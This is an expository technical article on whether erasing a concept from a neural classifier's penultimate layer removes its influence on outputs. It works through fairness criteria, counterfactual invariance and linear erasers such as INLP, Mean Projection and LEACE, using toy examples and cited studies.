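# Does Removing a Concept from a Classifier's Penultimate Layer Remove Its Influence on the Outputs?

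## What does it mean to remove a concept from a classifier's penultimate layer?

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the final layer gives every class a score. The lists produced by the earlier layers, called activations, usually contain more information than the task needs. For instance, a language model's activations for a short biography can reveal the person's gender as well as their profession. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes concept erasure as changing activations to remove an unwanted property while keeping as much task-relevant information as possible.

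One reason to remove a concept is fairness, since a model that classifies people by profession should not use their gender to do so. Another is privacy, which means that someone who obtains the activations cannot infer a sensitive attribute from them. A third is robustness, since an animal classifier that relies on the background fails when the background changes.

### The encoder and the output layer

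It helps to cut the network in two just before its last step. The *encoder* $h$ comprises every layer up to and including the last hidden one. It turns an input $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, the activations of the *penultimate layer*. The *output layer* $f$ turns that vector into class scores, so the whole classifier is $f(h(x))$. The output layer is usually linear: class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$, its score is

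$$s_k(x) = w_k^\top h(x) + b_k,$$

and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. (A further function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order.)

Researchers often work on $h(x)$ rather than on the input because nobody knows how to edit the input to change the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) point out in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that for most sensitive concepts in text, no known edit corresponds to a change in the concept. For example, no list of word swaps turns a man's tweet into the tweet a woman would have written.

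The penultimate layer is also small. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, it outputs 2,048 numbers per image, while some intermediate layers output as many as 800,000, according to *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023). A smaller layer takes less computation and reduces the risk of overfitting. With too many features and too few examples, a classifier trained to detect the concept can memorise its training set, and its accuracy on that set is then no evidence that the layer represents the concept.

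The output layer receives only $h(x)$. Kumar and colleagues note that the classifier on top cannot use features derived from the concept if the representation contains none. This is the main reason to remove a concept at this layer, but most of the difficulty is in showing that no such features remain.

Finally, linearity makes the layer easier to reason about. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) observed that the usual training loss directly pushes the last layer's features to make the classes linearly separable, while any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. For language models, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a formal theory that treats binary concepts as directions in activation space. The theory's guarantees hold only for the layer immediately before the final linear map. However, concepts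 can be easier to find in earlier layers. The survey also cites work on a 28-layer model in which linear detection and steering of traits such as sycophancy worked best at layer 15.

### Striped digits: concept, probe and spurious correlation

A toy dataset built by Klochkov and colleagues makes the remaining terms concrete. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and drew stripes across the background of every training image. The tilt depends on the digit: for digit $j$ they rotated the stripes by $\pi j/5$ radians, or 36 degrees per step, so a 1 has stripes at 36 degrees and a 2 at 72. (Digits five apart, such as 2 and 7, differ by half a turn, which leaves plain parallel stripes running in the same direction. Unless the pattern has some asymmetry, tilt alone narrows ten digits down to five pairs.)

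The *task label* is the digit, and the *concept* is whether the background is striped. A network trained on these images can lower its loss by using the pen strokes, the stripes or both, and its accuracy on more striped images won't show which it uses.

The link between tilt and digit is a *spurious correlation*, an association between concept and task label that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. Some authors use the term for the model's behaviour instead. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), for example, informally defines it as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. The distinction is useful because the association can be present in the data without the model depending on it.

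Veitch and colleagues describe two ways a concept and a label can become associated in real data without anyone adding the association deliberately. First, the two may share a hidden cause. For example, if people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, and their reviews also get more "helpful" votes, positive sentiment will be associated with helpfulness even if it doesn't cause it. Second, the association may come from how someone selected the sample. A dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews might include only the excellent horror films but most of the romantic comedies, so genre would predict rating more strongly in the dataset than among films in general.

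Whether an association counts as spurious is a judgement about the task. Stripes, for example, are a good cue for a zebra. The running example in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) is measuring how strongly a network's "zebra" score responds to stripes. To distinguish the network's activations for stripes from its other activations, the method uses a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images that do not. Such a collection is called a *concept dataset*. It can be small (some of the paper's experiments used about 30 images from a search engine), and it need not overlap with the training data.

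For the striped digits, Klochkov and colleagues tried two concept datasets. One contained MNIST digits with and without stripes, and the other contained handwritten letters with and without stripes, at random tilts. They needed a separate dataset because every training image has stripes, so a label for "stripes present" would be the same for every image and no method could learn the difference from it.

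A *probe* is a separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict the concept from a layer's activations. Training it leaves the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term, compared probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network. They used linear probes, mainly to predict the task label at each depth, but noted that the same procedure works for any factor with labels. In the striped-digit case, the researcher would compute $h(x)$ for each image in the concept dataset and fit a linear classifier to separate striped digits from plain ones. If the classifier does well on images not used to fit it, then $h(x)$ carries information about stripes. This doesn't show whether $f$ uses that information.

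### Two routes to removal

The first route acts during training. The researcher adds a *concept-erasing penalty* to the usual task loss, and this penalty grows with how well a probe can read the concept from the chosen layer. In the most common version, the probe is an *adversary*. Training alternates between improving the adversary's predictions of the concept and adjusting the network so that it still classifies well while the adversary fails. Ideally, the adversary ends up no more accurate than chance. Klochkov and colleagues use a variant that fits a linear probe on the concept dataset and penalises the size of its weights, a choice they call purely heuristic. The penalty measures the concept only at the chosen layer, but it feeds back through the whole encoder and can change earlier layers too. Adversarial training is also reputed to be unstable, so a failed removal may be due to poor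 optimisation rather than a limit in principle.

The alternative is to leave the trained encoder unchanged and apply a *post-hoc eraser*, a transformation inserted after $h(x)$. For example, an eraser might find the directions along which a probe separates the concept's values and remove the activations' variation along them. The researcher can then run the old output layer on the modified activations or fit a new one. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes the second option as typical, for example erasing gender from a language model's last hidden representation and then fitting a linear sentiment classifier on the result. Linear erasers aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess. Nonlinear erasers aim to defeat nonlinear predictors as well. Simai and colleagues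 (2026) describe existing methods as a choice between linear erasure, which is provable but incomplete, and nonlinear erasure, which is stronger but has weak guarantees. Their own method is meant to close this gap.

### Four meanings of influence

Removing a concept is meant to make the classifier's predictions "oblivious" to it, as Ravfogel and colleagues put it. That could mean at least four things, and a classifier can meet one standard while failing another, so whether removal at the penultimate layer works depends on which is meant. Privacy is a separate requirement that concerns what an outsider can infer from $h(x)$, whatever the outputs do. Below, $C$ is the value of the concept, $Y$ is the task label and $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's prediction, with two values each to keep the formulas short.

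The simplest test compares *output rates between concept values*. Does the classifier return a given answer equally often with and without the concept? The gap is

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid C=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid C=0)\right|,$$

and the fairness literature calls a gap of zero *demographic parity*. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that this standard can condemn a classifier that makes no mistakes. Suppose that 80% of borrowers in one group repay their loans and 60% in another. A predictor that is right about every borrower shows a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap comes from the world, and closing it means getting some borrowers wrong.

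They proposed comparing *output rates among examples with the same task label* instead. A classifier satisfies *equalized odds* if $\hat{Y}$ and $C$ are independent once $Y$ is fixed, and the usual measure of failure is the larger of the two gaps:

$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, C=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, C=0)\right|.$$

The perfect loan predictor now meets the condition. For digits, the classifier would have to answer "3" as often for striped images of a 3 as for plain ones. The original training set contains no plain 3s, so it can't be used to check this.

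Both comparisons use only the joint statistics of prediction, label and concept, so they are easy to compute. But Hardt and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish certain cases in which the variables depend on one another in different ways. Finding out whether the concept itself affects the output requires changing the concept while holding everything else fixed.

In this *counterfactual* sense, the concept has influence if changing only that concept in the input changes the prediction. An image $x$ of a striped 3 and a copy $x'$ without the stripes form a *counterfactual pair*. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant if its output is the same within every such pair, except for a set of probability zero. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure the drop in the score of the originally predicted class $k$, $s_k(x) - s_k(x')$, because comparing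 only the predicted classes would miss smaller effects. In one of their benchmarks, which uses composite photographs that pair waterbirds mostly with water and landbirds mostly with land, they keep the bird fixed and remove or replace the background. A background can add a lot to the "waterbird" score without determining the predicted class.

The last meaning concerns *accuracy when the correlation changes*. A classifier that relies on tilted stripes does well as long as tilt and digit go together and badly once they come apart. A common summary is *worst-group accuracy*:

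$$\min_{c,\,y}\; P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid C=c, Y=y).$$

Klochkov and colleagues made a second version of the digits with stripes on about 95% of the images, which gives 20 groups (ten digits, striped or plain). On a test set with the same mix, a classifier that got every plain digit wrong could still score about 95% overall, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Worst-group accuracy is a less direct sign of dependence on the stripes than a counterfactual pair, because a group can also score badly if the training data held few examples of it or if the stripes hide the strokes.

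How these standards relate depends on how the data were generated. Veitch and colleagues show that when the label causes the input, as when someone decides to write a 3 and then draws it, a counterfactually invariant classifier must satisfy equalized odds. When the input causes the label, as when a review's text affects how many helpful votes it gets, the classifier must instead satisfy demographic parity, provided that the concept and label are linked by a hidden common cause and not by how the sample was selected. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so a penalty that enforces the wrong one may fail to produce invariance or may discard more information than necessary.

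The converse does not hold, because adding stripes might turn some right answers wrong and an equal number of wrong answers right, which leaves every rate unchanged even though the concept still changes individual predictions. Under certain assumptions about the causal structure, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution remains the best invariant predictor after the spurious association shifts. A predictor that uses the stripes may still be more accurate on the original data.

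## If no trace of the concept is left in the penultimate layer, can the outputs still depend on it?

If the penultimate activations are statistically independent of the concept, so are the outputs. A classifier that answers "3" for 30% of striped images will also answer "3" for 30% of plain ones. But this rules out influence in only one of its four meanings, a difference in output rates between concept values. Changing the concept may still change the answer on every input. Output rates may also differ between concept values among examples with the same task label, and they must differ for any informative classifier built on these activations when the concept is associated with a two-valued task label in the data.

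### Why the outputs inherit independence

Let $H = h(X)$ be the penultimate activations of a random input $X$, so that $\hat{Y} = f(H)$, with $C$ and $Y$ as before. $H$ is independent of $C$ if its distribution is the same for every value of $C$, that is, if $P(H \in A \mid C=c) = P(H \in A)$ for every set $A$ of activation vectors and every value $c$.

Now pick any answer $k$, and let $A_k$ be the set of all activation vectors for which the output layer gives that answer. The classifier answers $k$ exactly when $H$ falls in $A_k$, so

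$$P(\hat{Y}=k \mid C=c) = P(H \in A_k \mid C=c) = P(H \in A_k).$$

The last expression does not contain $c$, so the output rate is the same for every value of the concept. The argument also applies to class scores or anything else computed from $H$, and $f$ need not be linear. Earlier layers may encode the stripes perfectly, but this doesn't change the result because the output layer receives only $H$.

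Information theory has a more general version, the *data-processing inequality*. The mutual information $I(C;H)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $H$ reduces uncertainty about $C$, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The information that $H$ and $\hat{Y}$ together carry about $C$ can be split up in two ways:

$$I(C;H) + I(C;\hat{Y} \mid H) = I(C;\hat{Y}) + I(C;H \mid \hat{Y}).$$

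The second term on the left is zero because the output adds no information about the concept once $H$ is known. The last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore $I(C;\hat{Y}) \le I(C;H)$.

Removal is rarely exact in practice, but the guarantee weakens gradually as more of the concept remains. Zhao and Gordon (2019) show in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the total variation distance between two groups' output distributions is at most the distance between their activation distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a yes/no classifier, the distance between outputs is the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes" outputs. If the activation distributions for striped and plain images are 0.05 apart, these rates differ by at most 5 percentage points.

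The same inequality gives a lower bound on how much of the concept remains after removal. Zhao and Gordon's 2019 experiment used census records in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. They trained a small network to predict income and an adversary to predict gender from the network's last hidden layer. Without the adversary, the network's rates of predicting a high income for men and women differed by 18.9 percentage points. With the heaviest adversarial penalty, the gap fell to 2.8 points, so the activation distributions for men and women must still have been at least 0.028 apart on the test data, however poorly the adversary predicted gender.

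### What the guarantee requires

The output layer must receive nothing except $H$. A direct connection from an earlier layer to the output layer breaks the chain, and so does a decision rule that looks at the concept again after scoring, such as a different acceptance threshold for each group. (The shortcut connections in networks like ResNet-50 are harmless here, because they all end before the penultimate layer.)

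The activations must also be fully independent of the concept, and a failed probe does not establish that. Ravfogel and colleagues analyse removal with *$\mathcal{V}$-information*, a variant of mutual information that counts only what a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract. The data-processing inequality does not hold for it in general, because processing can put existing information into a form that a weaker probe can use. Suppose an activation is 0 when the concept is absent and $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability, when it is present. Its average is 0 either way, so no linear probe does better than a constant guess, but its square is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

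Finally, independence depends on the data as well as the network, so an eraser fitted on one sample may leave traces of the concept in the next. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) points this out for LEACE, a linear eraser whose guarantee holds exactly on the sample used to fit it but not automatically on unseen data. Even with unlimited data, the dependence can return if the population changes in what accompanies the concept. But if stripes only become more common, and striped and plain images each look the way they did before, the distribution of $H$ given $C$ stays the same and $H$ and $C$ remain independent.

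### A concept that is undetectable and decisive

He et al. give a small example in which removal is perfect by the standard of independence. Let the task label $Y$ and the concept $C$ be independent fair bits. Let the penultimate layer have a single activation, $H = Y \text{ XOR } C$, which is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The output layer passes it on unchanged, so $\hat{Y} = H$.

| Task label $Y$ | Concept $C$ | Output | Output after flipping only $C$ |
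|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four rows are equally likely, and the output is 1 in half of the rows with $C=0$ and half of the rows with $C=1$. So $H$ is independent of the concept, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, can predict it better than chance. Yet flipping the concept flips the output in every row. Among examples with $Y=1$, the output is 1 when the concept is absent and 0 when it is present, so anyone who knows the task label can determine the concept exactly from the output.

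Kumar and colleagues point out that the output layer cannot use features derived from the concept if the representation contains none, but independence from the concept does not guarantee that it contains none. Here the layer's only feature is derived from the concept and is still independent of it. The label scrambles the concept like a random key, so the feature hides the concept only from someone who doesn't know the label.

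This classifier is right only half the time, but the same problem can occur in a more accurate one. Suppose the network outputs the correct label on 80% of inputs, selected by an irrelevant detail such as pen thickness, and outputs $Y \text{ XOR } C$ on the other 20%. Its accuracy is now 90%. The output is still 1 half the time for either value of the concept, and flipping the concept still changes the output on 20% of inputs.

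The example also shows how a change in the data can undo removal. Suppose the share of examples with $Y=1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while $Y$ and $C$ stay independent and the original XOR network's weights stay the same. When $C=0$, the output equals the label, so it is 1 with probability 0.9. When $C=1$, the output is the opposite of the label, so it is 1 with probability 0.1. The gap grows from zero to 80 percentage points, and a probe that previously did no better than chance now predicts the concept with at least 90% accuracy. In the more accurate version of the network, the gap rises from zero to 16 points, again with no change to the weights.

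### How many outputs can the concept change?

In the XOR example, comparing output rates within each task label would have revealed the dependence, but this check can also fail. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives the example of an output equal to $C \text{ XOR } U$, where $U$ is a fair coin toss independent of everything else. The output is independent of the concept $C$ overall and within every task label, but flipping $C$ always flips the output.

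They explain the gap by sorting inputs according to how the output responds to the concept. With a yes/no output and a two-valued concept, there are four possibilities: the output is always 0, is always 1, copies the concept, or reverses it. If the input's other features are independent of the concept, equal output rates for both values of the concept mean only that copying and reversing inputs are equally common, so their effects cancel. Counterfactual invariance requires that there be no inputs of either kind.

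If the classifier outputs 1 half the time, changing the concept could change its answer on any share of inputs, from none to all. In this simple setting, the maximum share depends on the output rate. By Fawkes and Evans's formulas, a classifier that outputs 1 on 10% of inputs, whatever the concept's value, can change its answer on at most 20% of all inputs. But independence alone sets no maximum, and they prove that adding further independence conditions doesn't change this.

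Fawkes and Evans also show in the same paper that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by the concept. If the concept affects every input variable, only a constant classifier is counterfactually invariant. How much this matters for images or text is debatable, because "almost all" excludes models with special structure by treating that structure as a coincidence. In one of their examples, the concept adds 2 to a number and the outcome depends only on whether that number is odd or even, so the outcome is invariant although the concept affects the number. Stripes that cover only the background of an image have similarly special structure, since they leave the pen strokes where they were, but gender in a biography may not.

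### Overall and within-label independence conflict

So far $Y$ and $C$ have been independent. But people usually want to remove a concept because it is associated with the task label, and then the two statistical standards, equal output rates overall and equal output rates within each task label, conflict. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, gives the well-known result that, for a two-valued label, both standards can hold only if the label is equally common in both groups or the predictor's outputs are unrelated to the label.

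The proof is short. Let $q_c = P(Y=1 \mid C=c)$ be the share of positive labels at concept value $c$, and let $r_y = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y)$ be the rate of positive outputs for label $y$. Suppose the output is independent of the concept within each label, so that $r_y$ is the same for both concept values. Averaging over labels gives

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid C=c) = r_0(1-q_c) + r_1 q_c = r_0 + (r_1 - r_0)\,q_c.$$

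Subtracting the case $c=0$ from the case $c=1$ gives the gap in overall output rates:

$$(r_1 - r_0)(q_1 - q_0).$$

This product is zero only if $r_1 = r_0$, meaning the output carries no information about the label, or $q_1 = q_0$, meaning the label is not associated with the concept.

The conflict can be large, as it is in a set of 19,237 chest radiographs that He and colleagues use. The task is to detect a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the concept is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, against 11% of those without. A detector that flags 90% of images with a pneumothorax and 10% of those without one, regardless of whether a tube is present, will flag about 80% of the images with a tube and 19% of the others. The rates differ this much even though the tube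 makes no difference to the rate among images with the same diagnosis.

If the penultimate layer is fully independent of the tube, the detector must answer "yes" at the same rate for images with and without a tube. If it makes no mistakes on images without a tube, it answers "yes" for 11% of them, so it can answer "yes" for only 11% of the images with a tube. Since 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, it misses at least seven out of eight of those cases. Zhao and Gordon prove that when the output rates are equal, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates, which is 77 percentage points here. If the output rates differ slightly, the bound falls by the size of the difference.

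In their income classifier, a moderate penalty cut the output gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points and raised the overall error only from 15.7% to 16.6%. Making the penalty ten times heavier cut the gap by another 0.4 points and raised the error to 20.1%.

A score has to compensate for the association in some way. He and colleagues work out the case in which it separates sick from healthy patients by the same average distance $d$ in both groups. For the groups' average scores to be equal, images with a tube must score lower than images without one and with the same diagnosis, by $d$ times the difference in base rates. In the radiographs that is about $0.77d$. Complete removal therefore forces conditional leakage, which means that among patients with the same diagnosis the score still carries information about the tube. (He and colleagues also measure this leakage and build an eraser that targets it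 within each label.)

The conflict is less strict with more than two task labels. Suppose reviews are negative, neutral or positive, in shares of 20%, 60% and 20% for one concept value and 40%, 20% and 40% for the other. A classifier that outputs "good" for every positive review, no negative reviews and a random half of the neutral ones will output "good" 50% of the time in both groups. It satisfies both standards and is informative, but it can't single out the neutral reviews. A classifier that labeled all three classes correctly would output "neutral" three times as often for the first group as for the second, so it wouldn't satisfy both standards.

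### Which independence is the right one?

If the aim is to equalise output rates, as under demographic parity, then overall independence is the goal by definition. If the aim is for the concept not to matter, whether overall independence is the right goal depends on how the data arose, as Veitch and colleagues showed. We can see why by considering a classifier that is invariant to the concept and uses only the part of the input that the concept does not affect.

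When the label causes the input, as with digits, this part is the pen strokes. Strokes and stripes are correlated in the training data only because both are correlated with the digit. Among images of a single digit, such as 3, they are unrelated, so the invariant classifier satisfies within-label independence. Its overall output rates still differ between striped and plain images, because strokes and stripes are related when all digits are taken together.

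When the input causes the label, the pattern reverses, and invariance implies independence overall but not necessarily within each label. In the example of book and clothing reviews, the type of product affects both how cheerful reviewers are and how many "helpful" votes their reviews get. Suppose the votes also depend on how clear a review is. If clarity and cheerfulness are unrelated across all reviews, a classifier that judges only clarity gives the same output rates for cheerful and gloomy ones. But among reviews with many votes, an unclear one probably got its votes because of the type of product, and people who review that type tend to be cheerful. Holding the label fixed therefore creates an association between clarity and cheerfulness, so enforcing independence within each label would penalise a classifier that ignores cheerfulness.

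The way the sample was selected can also change the answer. If both the label and the concept affect which examples enter the dataset, and the concept has no effect of its own on the label, then within-label independence follows, even though the input causes the label. Fawkes and Evans give a general rule that covers these cases. An invariant output is independent of the concept when we hold fixed a set of variables that accounts for every non-causal link between the two. Holding only the task label fixed may not be enough. If doctors insert tubes mainly for large pneumothoraces, and these are easier to see, even a detector that ignores tubes will catch more cases among patients who have one. A comparison of patients with the same diagnosis would then make the tube appear to influence the detector.

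Making $H$ independent of the concept makes the classifier's outputs independent of it overall. Suppose, however, that a two-valued label causes the input and is associated with the concept. The outputs of a counterfactually invariant classifier must then be independent of the concept within each label. An informative classifier built on $H$ cannot meet this condition, so complete removal rules out the invariance it was meant to produce. When the input causes the label and the association comes from a hidden common cause, removal at least enforces a condition that invariance requires. Veitch and colleagues' experiments with text classifiers support this distinction, since a penalty that didn't match the causal structure failed to reduce dependence on the concept or made it worse.

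Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) observe that methods that seek invariant representations often do worse than ordinary training when the data change. They avoid choosing between the two conditions by constraining the classifier directly with pairs of inputs that should receive the same prediction, and they prove that certain counterfactual pairs qualify. The approach works only where someone can produce such pairs, for example by changing the stripes on an image of a digit.

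## If only linear traces are removed, can the output layer still use the concept?

Yes, it can. A linear eraser makes each class's average score the same for examples with the concept as for examples without it. But the classifier predicts the class with the highest score on each input, so its predictions can still differ greatly between the two groups. With two classes, a theorem limits this difference if half of the examples have the concept and no linear threshold predicts the concept much better than chance. The theorem does not hold for more than two classes, though ordinary training does not necessarily produce the leakage that is then possible.

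### What equal means guarantee

The guarantee in the previous section required activations to be fully independent of the concept. Linear guardedness is a weaker condition. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) says that activations $H$ linearly guard the concept $C$ if no predictor of the form $b + WH$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. This covers squared error and log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, but not the error rate, which is not convex.

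They prove that the condition holds exactly when the activations have the same mean for every value of the concept:

$$E[H \mid C=c] = E[H] \quad \text{for every } c.$$

One direction follows from convexity. If the loss is convex, replacing each of a linear predictor's predictions with the average over the group of inputs that have the same concept value can't increase the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, that average is its prediction at the group's mean. If all groups share one mean, every input then gets the same prediction, so some constant guess does at least as well as any linear predictor.

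For the other direction, suppose that a share $\pi$ of examples have the concept, and that the two groups have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. Start with a logistic probe whose weights are all zero and which always predicts the concept with probability $\pi$. The gradient of its expected log loss with respect to the weights is

$$-\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Unless the means are equal, a small step along $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the loss, and the probe beats the constant guess.

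The means are equal if and only if every linear score has the same average for every concept value. Belrose and colleagues call this statistical parity, but it is weaker than the demographic parity defined earlier because it concerns average scores, not the answers the classifier derives from the scores.

Equal means are enough for full independence if the concept only shifts the activations, so that striped and plain images form clouds of the same shape centred on different points. A projection that removes the shift makes the two clouds coincide, so the outputs become independent of the concept too. How far linear removal falls short depends on how much the clouds differ in shape.

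### How linear erasers choose what to remove

A four-point dataset from *LEACE* is useful for comparing the methods. The first activation, $v_1$, is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the concept. The second is $v_2 = v_1 + c$, where $c$ is $+1$ if the concept is present and $-1$ if it is absent. The vectors with the concept are therefore $(1,2)$ and $(-1,0)$, with mean $(0,1)$. Those without it are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-2)$, with mean $(0,-1)$.

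*Iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP, comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It begins by training a linear probe to predict the concept. If the probe's weight vector is $w$, the method removes each activation vector's component along $w$:

$$v \;\leftarrow\; v - \frac{w^\top v}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

That probe now gives every input the same score, so it can no longer detect the concept. But other directions may still carry the concept, so the method trains a new probe on the projected vectors and removes its direction too. It repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the concept's more common value. For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension.

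For the four points, the separating line with the widest margin has $w = (-1,1)$. Removing this direction moves the vectors with the concept to $(1.5,1.5)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$, and the others to $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(-1.5,-1.5)$. The two groups still have different means. A second round could only remove the direction $(1,1)$, which would reduce every vector to zero, even though $v_1$ was harmless from the start.

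INLP also removes many directions on real data. In a 2020 experiment on GloVe vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, *Null It Out* ran INLP for 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so the two groups of word vectors evidently differed in more than their means.

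Removing one direction is enough to equalize the group means for a two-valued concept. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed Mean Projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. This method removes only the direction that joins the two group means. A single projection gave linear guarding comparable to 35 rounds of INLP and changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less, though INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations. On the four points, Mean Projection sets $v_2$ to zero and keeps $v_1$.

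R-LACE (2022) replaces the sequence of probes with a game between a logistic probe and a projection. The probe learns to predict the concept from the projected activations, while the optimiser adjusts the projection to increase the probe's loss. The user chooses how many directions to remove and keeps the projection that gives the highest loss. This resembles adversarial training, except that the encoder stays frozen and the adversary is linear.

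LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs no game and no sequence of probes. It is the linear eraser that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance, while making the group means equal. For an activation vector $v$, the formula is

$$r(v) = v - S^{1/2}\, P\, S^{+1/2}\,(v - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the activations, $S$ is their covariance matrix and $S^{+1/2}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $S^{1/2}$. The calculation runs from right to left:

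1. Subtract the mean, then multiply by $S^{+1/2}$. This *whitens* the data, so that every direction in which the activations vary has variance 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Apply $P$, which keeps only the part that lies in the directions correlated with the concept. For a two-valued concept there is one such direction, the whitened difference between the group means.
3. Multiply by $S^{1/2}$ to undo the whitening, and subtract the result from the original vector.

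On the four points, LEACE subtracts $(0,\, v_2 - v_1)$. Since $v_2 - v_1$ equals $c$, LEACE is computing the concept from the two activations and subtracting it from the second, which turns $(v_1, v_2)$ into $(v_1, v_1)$. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting $v_2$ to zero. Both results carry the same information, but LEACE's is closer to the activations the old output layer was trained on.

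LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 part-of-speech categories from the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet the categories could still be predicted more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. In a separate test on gender, LEACE was the only method that reduced a logistic probe's accuracy to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long.

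### Equal means, unequal answers

*Null It Out* proposed freezing the encoder, applying INLP to its output and refitting the output layer on the result. The paper concluded that the new output layer "cannot take Z into account", where $Z$ is the concept, because the layer is trained only on linearly guarded vectors. The following example, adapted from Ravfogel and colleagues' *Log-linear Guardedness*, contradicts that conclusion.

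For example, a penultimate layer could have two units whose activations form four equally common clusters at the corners of a square centered at the origin, with the concept present at two opposite corners. The activations with the concept and those without it both have mean $(0,0)$, so they are already linearly guarded and LEACE would leave them unchanged. The output layer has four classes, A to D, with zero offsets and weight vectors $(2,2)$, $(-2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,-2)$, respectively.

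| Activations | Concept | Scores for A, B, C, D | Answer | Is $v_1+v_2$ above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | present | 4, 0, −4, 0 | A | yes |
| $(-1,1)$ | absent | 0, 4, 0, −4 | B | no |
| $(-1,-1)$ | present | −4, 0, 4, 0 | C | no |
| $(1,-1)$ | absent | 0, −4, 0, 4 | D | no |

The softmax gives the correct corner a probability of $e^4/(e^4 + 2 + e^{-4})$, or about 0.96. Answers A and C occur only when the concept is present, and B and D only when it is absent, so the answer always reveals whether the concept is present. Yet each class score has the same average with and without the concept. Class A's score, for example, is 4 half the time and −4 the other half when the concept is present, and always 0 when it is absent, so it averages zero in both cases. The concept changes how each score is spread around its average, and choosing the highest score turns that difference into different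 answers.

Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the construction to any case where several flat boundaries cut the activation space into regions that each contain only one concept value. In these cases, some multiclass output layer reveals the concept almost completely, even when no linear probe can find it.

Belrose and colleagues acknowledge this kind of leakage but point out that recovering the concept takes a second classifier on top of the first, and that the two together are no longer linear. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help someone who cares about the outputs. With or without a second classifier, the first answers A for half of the inputs with the concept and for none of those without it.

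Even with only two classes, the output layer can still use the concept. For example, suppose it outputs "yes" when $v_1 + v_2$ is above 1. The last column of the table shows that this happens at only one corner, so the layer outputs "yes" 50% of the time when the concept is present and never when it is absent.

The gap can be even larger. Suppose an activation is always 0 for inputs without the concept. For inputs with the concept, it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both means are zero, so the activation is linearly guarded. But a threshold at 0.5 gives "yes" for 90% of inputs with the concept and for none without it.

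### The theorem for two-class outputs

Ravfogel and colleagues do prove a guarantee for two-class outputs, but it rests on a stricter kind of guardedness. They start from $\mathcal{V}$-information, the restricted form of mutual information from the previous section. For a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, it equals

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to C) = L_{\mathcal{V}}(C) - L_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid H).$$

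Here $L_{\mathcal{V}}(C)$ is the lowest average log loss a constant guess from the family can reach, and $L_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid H)$ is the lowest a predictor from the family can reach given $H$. The activations are $\varepsilon$-guarded if the difference between these losses is below $\varepsilon$. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains all logistic models and the difference is zero, this matches the definition in *LEACE* for log loss.

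With that family, the four clusters carry zero bits of $\mathcal{V}$-information about the concept, but the answer to "is $v_1 + v_2$ above 1?" carries about 0.31 bits. The output layer puts the concept in a form that a logistic model can use, so this kind of guardedness alone cannot guarantee that two-class outputs won't leak the concept.
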